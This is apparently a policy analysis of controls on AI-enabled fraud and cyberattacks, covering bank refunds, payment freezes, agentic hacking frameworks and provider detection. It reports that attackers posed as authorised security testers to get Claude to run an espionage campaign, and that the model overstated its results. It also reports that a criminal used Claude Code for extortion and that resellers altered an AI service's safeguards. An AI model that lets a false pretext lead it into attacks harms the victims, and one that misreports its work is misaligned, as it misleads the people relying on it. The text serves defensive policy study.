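Developers can have safe havens too. A European regulator can fine a foreign company that does business in Europe or restrict its access to the market. It has much less power over a company that publishes a model's weights from abroad and earns nothing in Europe, and it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. A fraudster who runs one of those copies on his own computer has no provider to refuse him, so the only remaining chance to stop him before his victim loses her money may be when he contacts her or when she tries to pay.

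## AI-enabled fraud

A fraudster who runs a copied model on his own computer still has to reach a victim, persuade her, receive her money and move it somewhere safe. He needs a phone network or an online platform to reach her, and usually a bank to take her money. A government can pressure those companies even if it never finds him.

### Four stages of a fraud

| Stage | What AI changes | Who can act there |
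|---|---|---|
| Contact | Messages and fake adverts cost less and work in any language | Phone companies and platforms can block senders and adverts |
| Persuasion | One person can run many fluent conversations, with cloned voices and faces | AI providers can ban accounts, and police or banks can warn the victim |
| Payment | Not much, though a cloned voice may pass a telephone banking check | The victim's bank can delay or refuse the transfer |
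| Laundering | Faked documents and faces help criminals open accounts | The receiving bank can refuse the customer or freeze the money |

AI matters least at the payment stage. A transfer looks the same to the bank whether a person or a model talked the customer into it, so a control on payments doesn't have to detect AI and won't stop working when models improve. (A model can coach the woman to lie to her bank, but so can a person.)

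Convictions are rare because cases drop out at every stage, and modest controls at each stage of a fraud can combine in the same way to stop most frauds. If controls at each of the four stages stop 30% of the frauds that get that far, only 24% succeed. But if AI also lets criminals attempt four times as many frauds, there will be almost as many victims as there were without the controls.

### How much fraud involves AI

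The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These make up about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI did not publish comparable figures for earlier years, so it is not yet possible to measure a U.S. trend.

In Britain, the City of London Police found that fraud reports in which victims identified AI rose from 193 to 956 in the year to March 2026, and the losses from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Many of these victims had seen a video in which a celebrity or other public figure appeared to recommend an investment.

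Both counts depend on the victim noticing the AI and mentioning it. A celebrity video is easy to recognise as a fake afterwards, perhaps because someone has published a warning about it. The retired woman, who only exchanged text messages, would not know that a model wrote the ones she received. The counts may also include scams that did not use AI, if people mention AI because the scam claimed to sell AI trading software.

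The FBI notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. This is probably true, but the gap between that total and the losses linked to AI doesn't demonstrate it, since some of those scams presumably used no AI. Comparing the United States with the UK gives better evidence that the counts are unreliable. In the United States, complaints that mention AI make up 7.3% of investment fraud losses. *City of London Police's UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) puts total reported losses at £879.8 million, so the UK share can hardly be more than 1.1%, even if all of the £9.6 million in AI-linked losses came from investment fraud. Criminals use much the same methods in both countries, so the sevenfold difference probably has more to do with how people report fraud than with how criminals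 commit it.

The fivefold British rise is hard to interpret for the same reason. Criminals surely used AI more, but the public also heard more about deepfakes, and the national reporting service changed midway through the year. Nobody knows what share of fraud involves AI, and as models become more convincing, victims will get worse at telling whether AI was used.

### What an AI provider can notice

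A model's provider often can't tell a single fraudulent message from a lawful one, but it has a better chance if it looks at many conversations together. One user who asks for help with an affectionate reply may just be shy. If 200 accounts share a payment card and all ask for affectionate replies written as the same widowed engineer, whose salary is stuck in a foreign bank, the pattern is enough for the provider to suspect a romance scam, whatever the wording of each message.

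AI providers do find fraud operations that use their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Anthropic's model Claude, among others, for writing romance scam messages. The bot's operator was an easier target than its users, because cutting off the operator affected all of them. The users could still move to another model.

Banning a fraudster may be less valuable than what the AI provider learns before the ban. A fraudster's prompts may include the web address he sends victims to or the number of the bank account that will receive their money. A bank that gets the number can investigate the account and block it without knowing who the fraudster is. Potential victims can also use AI to protect themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used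 it to run them.

### Freezing the money

Once a payment has gone through, the victim's best hope is that the money is still in the account that received it. *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the FBI's Recovery Asset Team tries to freeze it there. The victim files a complaint with the bank details, and if the case meets the team's criteria, the team asks a known contact at the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can send a request there too. For transfers abroad, it works with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and foreign police.

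In 2025 the FBI used this process in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. It froze 61% of the money in domestic transfers and, by subtraction, about 52% in international ones.

The amount recovered depends on how quickly the account is frozen, because thieves empty it as fast as they can. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the remaining money leaves every 12 hours. A freeze after six hours would save 71% of the original amount, after one day 25%, and after three days less than 2%. Criminals who take over a victim's account may also split the money into 50 or more simultaneous transfers to several banks, which gives the team far more accounts to chase in the same few hours.

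The FBI can get a bank to respond when private parties have failed. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal who had impersonated their lawyers. The real lawyers contacted the receiving bank several times without success. When an FBI team asked, the bank confirmed it had the full amount on hold.

Most victims have less than a 58% chance of getting their money back. The FBI used the process for only 0.4% of the complaints it received in 2025, and those cases involved about $300,000 on average. The money it froze came to about 3% of all reported losses. Freezing money also doesn't guarantee its return, especially when several victims have paid into the same account. Cryptocurrency investment scams accounted for $7.2 billion of the losses. Banks can't recall cryptocurrency transfers, although an exchange can sometimes freeze coins that arrive there.

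The British figure is much lower: victims' banks recovered 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). British transfers usually arrive almost immediately, and the figure includes frauds that victims discovered weeks or months later, so it is probably a better guide to an ordinary case.

### Victims who do not know yet

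In a long investment scam, the victim may keep paying for months because a fake website shows her profits growing. While she believes it, she won't report the scam, so investigators have to find her. In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI and the US Secret Service identify people who are sending money to cryptocurrency scams and tell them they are being defrauded.

Agents notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. One man was about to cash out $750,000 from his pension account, and a woman was planning to sell her house to invest another $500,000. The agents referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

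The FBI estimates that these warnings saved victims $226 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each. This is a guess about what people would have paid otherwise, and the FBI is judging its own work. But even a quarter of that would be about $15,000 per person, which seems like a large saving for a phone call. The operation's main limitation is that it is small compared with the 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI received that year. A real call from the FBI can also sound like a scam, and more than 32,000 people complained about government impersonators in 2025.

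British bank staff give similar warnings in person. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, they call the local police when a customer in the branch seems to be the victim of a fraud. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade association UK Finance, credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. There were 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests, so about 99% of the calls did not lead to an arrest. In one case that did, two roofers had followed their customers to the bank to collect another £15,000 and were waiting outside in their van. The man who defrauds the retired woman is abroad, so the police can't arrest him at the bank, but the cashier can still talk her out of paying him.

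### Making banks pay

British banks have a strong reason to have that conversation. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most customers who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, a crime the industry calls authorised push payment fraud. If the woman lost £10,000 this way, her bank would normally have to refund her within five business days, though it could deduct £100. The receiving bank would then bear half the cost. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim. A bank can refuse if the customer was seriously careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself.

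This uses Becker's idea of punishment as a price, but a company that can't disappear has to pay it. Many large banks already refunded customers under a voluntary code, so the biggest change was for the receiving bank. Before, a bank that let a criminal open an account generally lost nothing when the victim's money passed through it. Now it pays half of the refund, which gives it a reason to check new customers and watch for suspicious deposits. One firm told Frontier Economics that the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls and was "the main driver behind the investment" that followed.

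Frontier, which the Payment Systems Regulator hired to evaluate the rule, compared scams in the rule's first year with those in the last nine months of 2023. After seasonal adjustment, the monthly value of scams fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year. Every bank came under the rule at the same time, so there was no control group. Frontier's best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%.

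Some of that pattern would have appeared without the rule, because firms with an unusually bad nine months tend to do better afterwards. But falls of up to 94% are too large to dismiss as luck, and the firms said the rule had made them act. Frontier's conclusion that the rule caused at least part of the fall seems right.

There is little sign so far that expecting a refund makes people take less care or invent frauds. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and people who have never heard of it can't become careless because of it. By value, banks rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution and 0.5% as fraudulent. These rates are weak evidence, though, because banks also said that carelessness was hard to prove, and a few suspected more false claims than they could show.

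Displacement is a bigger problem. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. It also doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, where losses rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began before the rule. Frontier puts the extra cost to banks at £44 million to £56 million a year, for a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused all of the growth in international scams, and if scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

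So in money terms the rule may only have broken even. But that calculation leaves out the distress that victims avoided, and it assumes fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. If AI was making fraud grow, the rule prevented more of it than the comparison suggests. The rule also gets victims their money back, which prosecution does not reliably do. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months victims recovered 88% of the money they lost to scams that the rule covers.

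### Why reported losses still rose

According to UK Finance, losses to authorised fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. This conflicts less directly with Frontier's result than it seems to, because UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim pays. In one sample, investment scams took about 18 months on average to be reported, so many of the losses in the 2025 total date from before the refund rule.

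The delay is a weaker explanation for the newest figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised fraud rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and that the number of cases rose by 25%. Losses to advance fee fraud, in which the victim pays upfront for a loan or prize that never arrives, rose by 73%. People usually notice these frauds sooner than they notice fake investments. Frontier had already found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams. Fraud seems to be growing again, whatever the rule achieved in its first year.

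The type of fraud has changed too. When a criminal poses as a bank or the police, as in the retired woman's case, the customer's bank can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer typed. Losses to that type fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. But losses rose 35% in scams where victims pay the person or company they mean to pay, such as a fake investment firm or an online lover. The name check doesn't help there, and customers who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings.

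AI probably contributed to the rise in fraud losses. In City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026), Ruth Ray of UK Finance says that it "lowers the barrier to entry" for criminals. The loss figures in UK Finance's annual report don't record whether AI was involved, so they can't show how much of the rise it caused. In the same report, the security company BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, while confirmed cases across the industry rose by 7%. The samples differ and BioCatch sells fraud detection, but this is what one would expect if AI made scams easier to attempt and banks stopped most of the extra attempts.

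### Phone companies and platforms

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised fraud cases began online and 16% by phone or text, but each channel accounted for a third of the losses. The average loss was about £1,300 for cases that began online and about £4,700 for those that began by phone or text. The bank can't see the fraudster's conversations with the customer, which may have gone on for weeks before she opens her banking app.

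UK Finance has a good case that others should share the cost of fraud, although the banks it represents would benefit. A platform that earns money from a fraudulent advert and pays nothing when the fraud succeeds has little financial reason to check adverts closely. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

Britain, Australia and Singapore divide the responsibility differently.

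| Country | Who pays the victim | Duties on phone companies and platforms | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Both banks, for most domestic transfers | Platforms must act against illegal content; phone companies have mostly made voluntary commitments | £484 million in 2024, £576 million in 2025 (authorised fraud only) |
| Australia | Any covered company that broke its duties | A 2025 law lets the government impose the same basic duties on both as on banks | A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.0 billion in 2024 |
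| Singapore | For phishing, the bank if it broke its duties, otherwise the phone company if it broke its own | Phone companies must filter texts; police can give platforms orders | S$1.1 billion in 2024, then 13% lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier |

Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to deal with fraudulent posts since March 2025. The Home Office expects a separate duty on paid adverts to take effect in 2027, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Fines of that size are a serious threat to a large platform, but none of the money would go to fraud victims.

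Australia's Scams Prevention Framework allows the government to require banks, phone companies and some platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of more than A$50 million. A victim gets compensation only if a company failed in its duties, which is harder to prove than the fraud itself. This gives every company a reason to act, but also a reason to blame the others, and the victim may have to wait while they argue.

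Singapore's framework is narrower. It covers phishing, where a criminal uses stolen login details to take the money himself, but not cases where the victim makes the transfer, so the retired woman would get nothing from it. For people like her, Singapore relies more on the police, who since July 2025 have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe she is being defrauded, for 30 days at a time. This is a remarkable power over an innocent person's money, but it might have helped the woman who wanted to sell her house.

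The loss trends can't show which system is best, because the three countries count different things and Australian losses fell before the new duties applied. Those losses fell after a national centre opened in 2023 to share reports between companies and the authorities, which is weak evidence that coordination helps. Singapore also made caning mandatory for scammers in late 2025, with a minimum of six strokes, but its losses had already started falling.

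### What the police add

The British government doesn't expect enforcement alone to prevent online fraud, so its Online Crime Centre is meant to combine police work with prevention by companies. The Home Office gives the example of criminals who load many stolen cards onto one phone's digital wallet. The centre would work out which weakness they exploit and get companies to fix it, while police go after the websites that sell the card details. The centre was due to start in April 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether it works. The government concedes that legal uncertainties about sharing data remain.

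Only police can make arrests, and some arrests stop a lot of fraud. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people over scams that had taken $48.7 million from more than 600 Americans. Six arrests for 600 victims is a far better ratio than courts achieve with ordinary complaints. The victims' combined complaints encouraged the Indian police to pursue the case.

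AI may make raids like this less useful if software replaces the people on the phones. Criminals will still need accounts to receive the money, so the people who supply those accounts could become a better target than the people who write the messages. British banks disrupted 12,438 such "money mules" in 2025, according to UK Finance. A bank can close a mule's account, but finding the recruiter takes an investigation.

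The banks fund a specialist police unit that has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, about 50 a year. UK Finance estimates that the unit prevented £273 million of losses in 2025, up from £65 million the year before. The size of the jump suggests that a few big cases dominate the estimate, which may also be generous because UK Finance helps run the unit.

Investigating one fraud can also help stop another. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a criminal posing as a title company, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The earlier freeze had made the receiving bank suspicious, so it asked the city's bank to check the payment instructions, and the city's bank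 recalled the payment.

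## AI-enabled cyberattacks

A bank can sometimes freeze a stolen payment, but nobody can take back a company's customer records once a hacker has copied them. The authorities can still warn the customers and look for the hacker. To prevent the theft, a control has to stop the hacker before they reach the database, and AI has shortened the time available to do that.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued security updates at record rates since June, but that by late September 2026 nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked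 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers use what the agencies call agentic offensive frameworks. These connect a language model to hacking tools, so a person can describe a goal in ordinary words and leave most of the steps to the model. Security testers built such software to attack systems with the owner's permission. The best known is Artex, which its developer published for free in July. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals were using it by August, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

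On 5 December the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) A few days earlier, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Neither agency gives a number. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

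These agencies investigated the incidents and found the tools, so there is little doubt that AI was involved, but they don't report what share of all incidents involved it. Japan, by contrast, has a good count of incidents but no information about AI. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a table of recent data leaks from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, lists between 163 and 185 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Reports rose from about six a day in spring to 52 a day in October.

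The table does not mention AI, but Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that the attackers used AI to research and breach their targets. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that the office saw attackers search Japanese websites exhaustively for a way in, then take personal data fairly quickly. An AI agent would behave this way, but so would a patient person using ordinary scanning software. The office does not estimate what share of the 830 involved AI.

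The number of reports can also grow faster than the number of attacks. If a company's contractor loses its data, both may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies because they all used the same customer data service. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October (2,094). The government's public warnings between 6 and 9 October may also have led companies to look for intrusions they had missed. The NCSC says that the frameworks are easy to detect, so victims may notice a larger share of these attacks than of older ones.

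An FBI notice of 13 November shows how easily one attack can turn into thousands of victims. It says that a breach involving customers of a backup service "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", the separate organisations whose systems those customers managed. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the notice from six days later, reports only "attempted sign-ins" to the same 2,250.

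Officials attributed most of a series of American outages in November to technical faults rather than hackers, although some people had blamed AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

Greig reports that companies that help victims recover from breaches told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Their clients aren't representative either, and the figure includes attacks without AI. But these firms have to send someone to each breach, so their count is less vulnerable to double reporting. Their range seems a safer guess for the rise in serious attacks than Japan's ninefold increase.

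### Three hours to break in, eight months to arrest

Police in Tokyo took eight months to arrest a 15-year-old who lived nearby and confessed. At three hours per intrusion, a person running attacks back to back could complete nearly 2,000 in that time. Most attempts fail and people need breaks, but a framework can run several attacks at once, so this estimate is not unreasonable.

Speed alone would not overwhelm the police if the number of attacks stayed the same. Burglary takes minutes, and detectives have always needed longer than that. The difficulty comes from speed and low cost together, because they let the same number of attackers produce more cases, while each case still needs about as much work from detectives, lawyers and foreign authorities as before. The share that police can investigate is

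share investigated = cases police can take on ÷ cases reported

so every extra attack lowers it unless capacity grows at the same rate. Suppose Japanese police could take on 50 of these cases a month, an invented figure, and that October went on as it began.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Share investigated at 50 a month | Capacity needed to keep April's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 30% | 50 |
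| July | 212 | 24% | 64 |
| September | 303 | 17% | 91 |
| October, at the rate of the first 16 days | about 1,610 | 3% | about 480 |

With the response firms' more cautious figures, the share falls less steeply, from 30% to between 15% and 23%. But English police forces took five years to increase their specialist cybercrime and fraud staff by 31%, and attacks may have risen by that much in one year. Private capacity is short too. The headline of the Reuters report was about overwhelmed firms turning hacking victims away.

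The calculation treats every report as a separate case, so it underestimates what the police can do. If one person is behind 300 of the reports, one successful investigation resolves them all. An arrest may therefore prevent more crime than it used to, because the person arrested was committing more crimes. This is true only if the police can tell which reports involve the same person, which is harder when hundreds of people use the same free software and leave similar traces.

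American officials seem to accept that victims can't wait for arrests. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, on Countershift, a new programme meant to help organisations "stay prepared, respond faster, and streamline reporting". Skinner reports that the bureau announced no arrests or charges when it published its warning on 5 December. Investigations that began in October are unlikely to have finished by then, so the lack of arrests or charges is not evidence that they will fail.

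### Campaigns that an AI company noticed

When an attacker uses a model through its developer's service, the developer may discover the attack before the police do, and sometimes before the victims do. Anthropic disclosed three such campaigns in 2025.

| Campaign | Targets | Known length | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, disclosed in August | At least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services | About a month | Banned the accounts, built new detection tools, told authorities |
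| Espionage in Vietnam, disclosed in August | Telecommunications companies, government databases and agriculture | Nine months | Banned the accounts |
| Espionage in several countries, disclosed in November | About 30 organisations | Not published | Banned the accounts over ten days, warned victims, told authorities |

In the first case a single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, at almost every stage, including deciding how much money to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and did not encrypt anything, so backups would not have protected the victims.

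The November case was more automated. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running authorised tests. Only a few of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but published little technical evidence that outsiders could check.

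Anthropic announced no arrest in any of the three cases. But ten days to map a campaign, cut off the attackers and warn the victims is fast compared with the average of ten months for one mutual legal assistance request. A provider can do this without identifying the user or convincing a court. However, the attackers lose little, because a group that can break into a ministry can open another account.

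The Vietnamese campaign is a reason not to take too much comfort from the other two. If it ran for nine months, Anthropic's monitoring either missed it for most of that time or recognised it only in retrospect. Campaigns that a provider never notices don't appear in its reports. Anthropic has discussed its failures more openly than it had to, and its models and methods have changed since, so the nine months may be weak evidence of how well it detects campaigns now.

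By autumn 2026, much of the news came from companies that run networks and sell security. Greig reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all published findings in November about attackers who used the new frameworks. These companies could see the attacks arriving, whichever model was directing them.

### Old weaknesses, searched exhaustively

According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and AI hacking frameworks give a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. Its blog post concludes that "cyber security best practice" can prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen. CISA agrees that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques or the vulnerabilities. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, finds the same message in alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

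Attacks could rise sharply even if nothing about them is new, because AI agents can examine many more systems than human attackers can. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems connected to the internet, each with a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, such as a password left in a public file. A human attacker with time to examine 20 of the systems has a 2% chance of finding such a mistake, while an agent that examines all 1,000 has a 63% chance. The company was just as poorly protected before such agents existed, but checking every system was too tedious to be worth an attacker's time.

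This makes "best practice" harder than it sounds. To get the agent's chance back down to 2%, the company would have to cut its mistakes from one in 1,000 systems to one in 50,000. Taking 900 of the systems off the internet would lower the chance to about 10%, even if no one became more careful, which may be why CISA's first recommendation is to limit internet-facing systems. Its other recommendations are to install updates promptly, use logins that a fake website can't steal, and give each account and program only the permissions it needs.

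Security updates have become more urgent because attackers now learn to exploit published flaws sooner. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* warns that organisations have less time to install a fix and should assume that someone will get in. Suppose the number of unprotected systems halves every ten days after a fix comes out. An attacker who needs 30 days to exploit the flaw finds 12.5% of systems still unprotected, while one who needs three days finds 81%. To get back to 12.5%, defenders would have to halve the number every day, which is ten times as fast.

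Some organisations can't install updates quickly. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on the machines that monitor patients, and a small firm may have no one responsible for updates. Defenders could use AI agents to speed this up, but Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely for now. A company may have to stop its factory if its own agent crashes a server, whereas an attacker loses very little when that happens. Chismon also considers ideas for autonomous defence too immature to rely on yet.

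### Fixing the product before the customer gets it

Secure defaults shift the work of protecting users to software makers. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 routers with the same password and 95% of buyers change it, attackers can still use that password to get into the other 500. If each router comes with its own password, those 500 buyers are protected without doing anything. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require secure default settings for most products with digital elements from December 2027. Like the rule that makes banks refund fraud victims, these laws apply to companies that regulators can find and penalize.

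Under early access, a developer gives its strongest model to software makers and public bodies first, so that they can find flaws in their own code before attackers do. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which government teams used frontier models to scan the public code of British departments, with help from the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The government publishes most of its code by default, so attackers can run the same search. The paper also cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

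Software makers released security updates at a record rate over the summer, which suggests that many of them are finding flaws, though it doesn't show how many they found with early access to a model. Each fix can protect every customer who installs it, including those who have never heard of the flaw, so it can protect far more people than even the most productive arrest. But attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. If makers find flaws faster than customers can install the fixes, customers who are slow to update could be worse off for a while.

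### Does the Centre's finding make controls on models unnecessary?

Opponents of regulating AI models can cite the NCSC's judgement that ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks. They could argue that the organisations that neglected it are at fault, and that a government should fix that before it burdens AI developers. The attackers also mostly did without the best models. Chinese models, especially a cheap series from DeepSeek, were the most common on the copies of Artex that the FBI examined. Safeguards on the strongest American models would not have prevented attacks that didn't use those models.

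I would accept this as a description of the autumn.

The Centre's sentence about familiar weaknesses is a weaker guide to 2027. On 1 December, a week after the blog post on those weaknesses, the Centre published another, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute has built, although its designers had planted no flaw in it. A model that can do this may get into a real network whose owners have followed all the usual advice. Greig also mentions an Amazon report of hackers who allegedly used a framework to discover an unknown flaw while breaching universities in Asia, so the exceptions the Centre allowed for by writing "nearly" already matter.

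Good security practice and developers' safeguards therefore deal with different attacks. Good practice by potential victims stops attacks that use a cheap model to check many systems for weaknesses. Restrictions on the strongest models delay attacks that good practice would not stop, but the delay may last only months, until open-weight developers catch up. Governments can pursue both, because developers bear most of the cost of their own safeguards. If a government had to choose, paying for software updates at hospitals and town councils would probably have prevented more harm in 2026.

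### Cheap models and resold access

The NCSC says attackers use cheap, capable open models and buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. These two sources call for different responses.

Resellers use stolen credentials or false accounts to access a provider's service, then sell that access to others. The provider sees the reseller's account but not the customers behind it, so banning it cuts off many users without identifying any of them. Resale therefore also undermines the records that might otherwise lead police to an attacker. Providers have a financial motive to stop it, since they or their honest customers pay for the computing when access is stolen.

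In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service, altered what the service could do and resold access, mostly to people who wanted to make abusive images. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. A civil suit requires less proof than a prosecution and can take down a website wherever its owner lives. Resellers also need to advertise and keep their customers' trust, which makes them vulnerable to the kind of disruption that hurt LockBit.

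Open-weight models are harder to deal with because a person who runs one privately has no account that a provider could close. The Artex framework also spreads through copies that people run privately. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer withdrew Artex on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Copies stayed in circulation. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The withdrawal did not stop Artex from spreading, though it might have spread even faster if the original had stayed up.

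Prosecuting the developer would be difficult even if China were willing. The developer published Artex for authorised testing, and evidence that strangers committed crimes with it would not be enough to prove that the developer wanted them to.

Companies that rent out computing power may offer more opportunity to detect attacks. The most capable open-weight models need several expensive chips, so many attackers probably use a hosting service instead of their own machines. Such a service could watch for attacks much as Anthropic does, and a government could require it to. Attackers would then move to smaller models or to hosts in countries without the rule, and honest customers would lose some of the privacy that attracted them to open models. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many attackers use hosts that a regulator can reach, which nobody seems to have measured.

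### State-backed attackers

Governments have never relied mainly on criminal law to stop other governments from spying on them. Intelligence officers who hack a foreign ministry are doing their jobs, and their government will not hand them over. Victims' governments respond with sanctions, expulsions, public accusations, counter-operations and sometimes a negotiated agreement. In September 2015, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither country would steal business secrets online to help its own companies, though the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage.

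It would therefore be unfair to count state campaigns as failures of policing. They still matter for the choice of controls, because states now use the same tools as criminals. Greig reports that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using Artex, and that Google found another of the frameworks in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Sharing tools saves a state some effort and makes its attacks harder to trace, because an investigator who finds Artex on a server learns almost nothing about who put it there. Before imposing sanctions, a government needs some confidence about who was responsible, and wrongly accusing a state can do more damage than wrongly accusing an individual.

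A provider's ban hinders a state less than it hinders a criminal, since a state can train its own model or commandeer one. Warning victims is more useful, because an intelligence service may want to stay inside a network for years, and a company that learns of the intrusion after ten days can end it, even if the hackers are never punished.

Software updates and secure default settings protect against attackers even when nobody knows who they are, so they also help against states. But a well-funded state agency can keep looking for a weakness after a criminal would have moved to an easier target, and it has the money to search for flaws nobody else has found. Giving defenders early access to new AI models probably matters most against states, because it lets software makers look for the same flaws first.

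Criminal law can still sometimes reach the contractors that states hire. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man at Milan's airport after he flew to Italy on holiday. The United States, which had requested the arrest, accuses him of hacking American universities in 2020 and 2021 to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines under the direction of Chinese state security.

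## Biological misuse

Nobody can recall a contagious disease once it has started to spread, whereas a company can rebuild its network after a cyberattack and a bank can refund a customer's lost savings. Biological attacks are also very rare, and some of the people who attempt them expect to die or do not care about prison. The threat of punishment does little to deter them, so the police have to stop them before they act, or some other control has to block the attack.

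### When one attacker is enough

Suppose 100 people would each steal £100,000 by fraud if they thought they could get away with it. Together they would take £10 million. If the threat of punishment deters 99 of them, the loss falls by 99%, to £100,000.

Now suppose 100 people would each try to start the same epidemic, which would kill a million people. These losses don't add up the way fraud losses do, because once a disease has spread everywhere, a second release kills few extra people. What matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

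expected deaths = 1,000,000 × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where n is the number of people who try and s is each one's chance of success.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths, 100 attackers | Expected deaths, one attacker | Share of the harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 634,000 | 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 10% | almost 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 50% | almost 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| 90% | almost 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |

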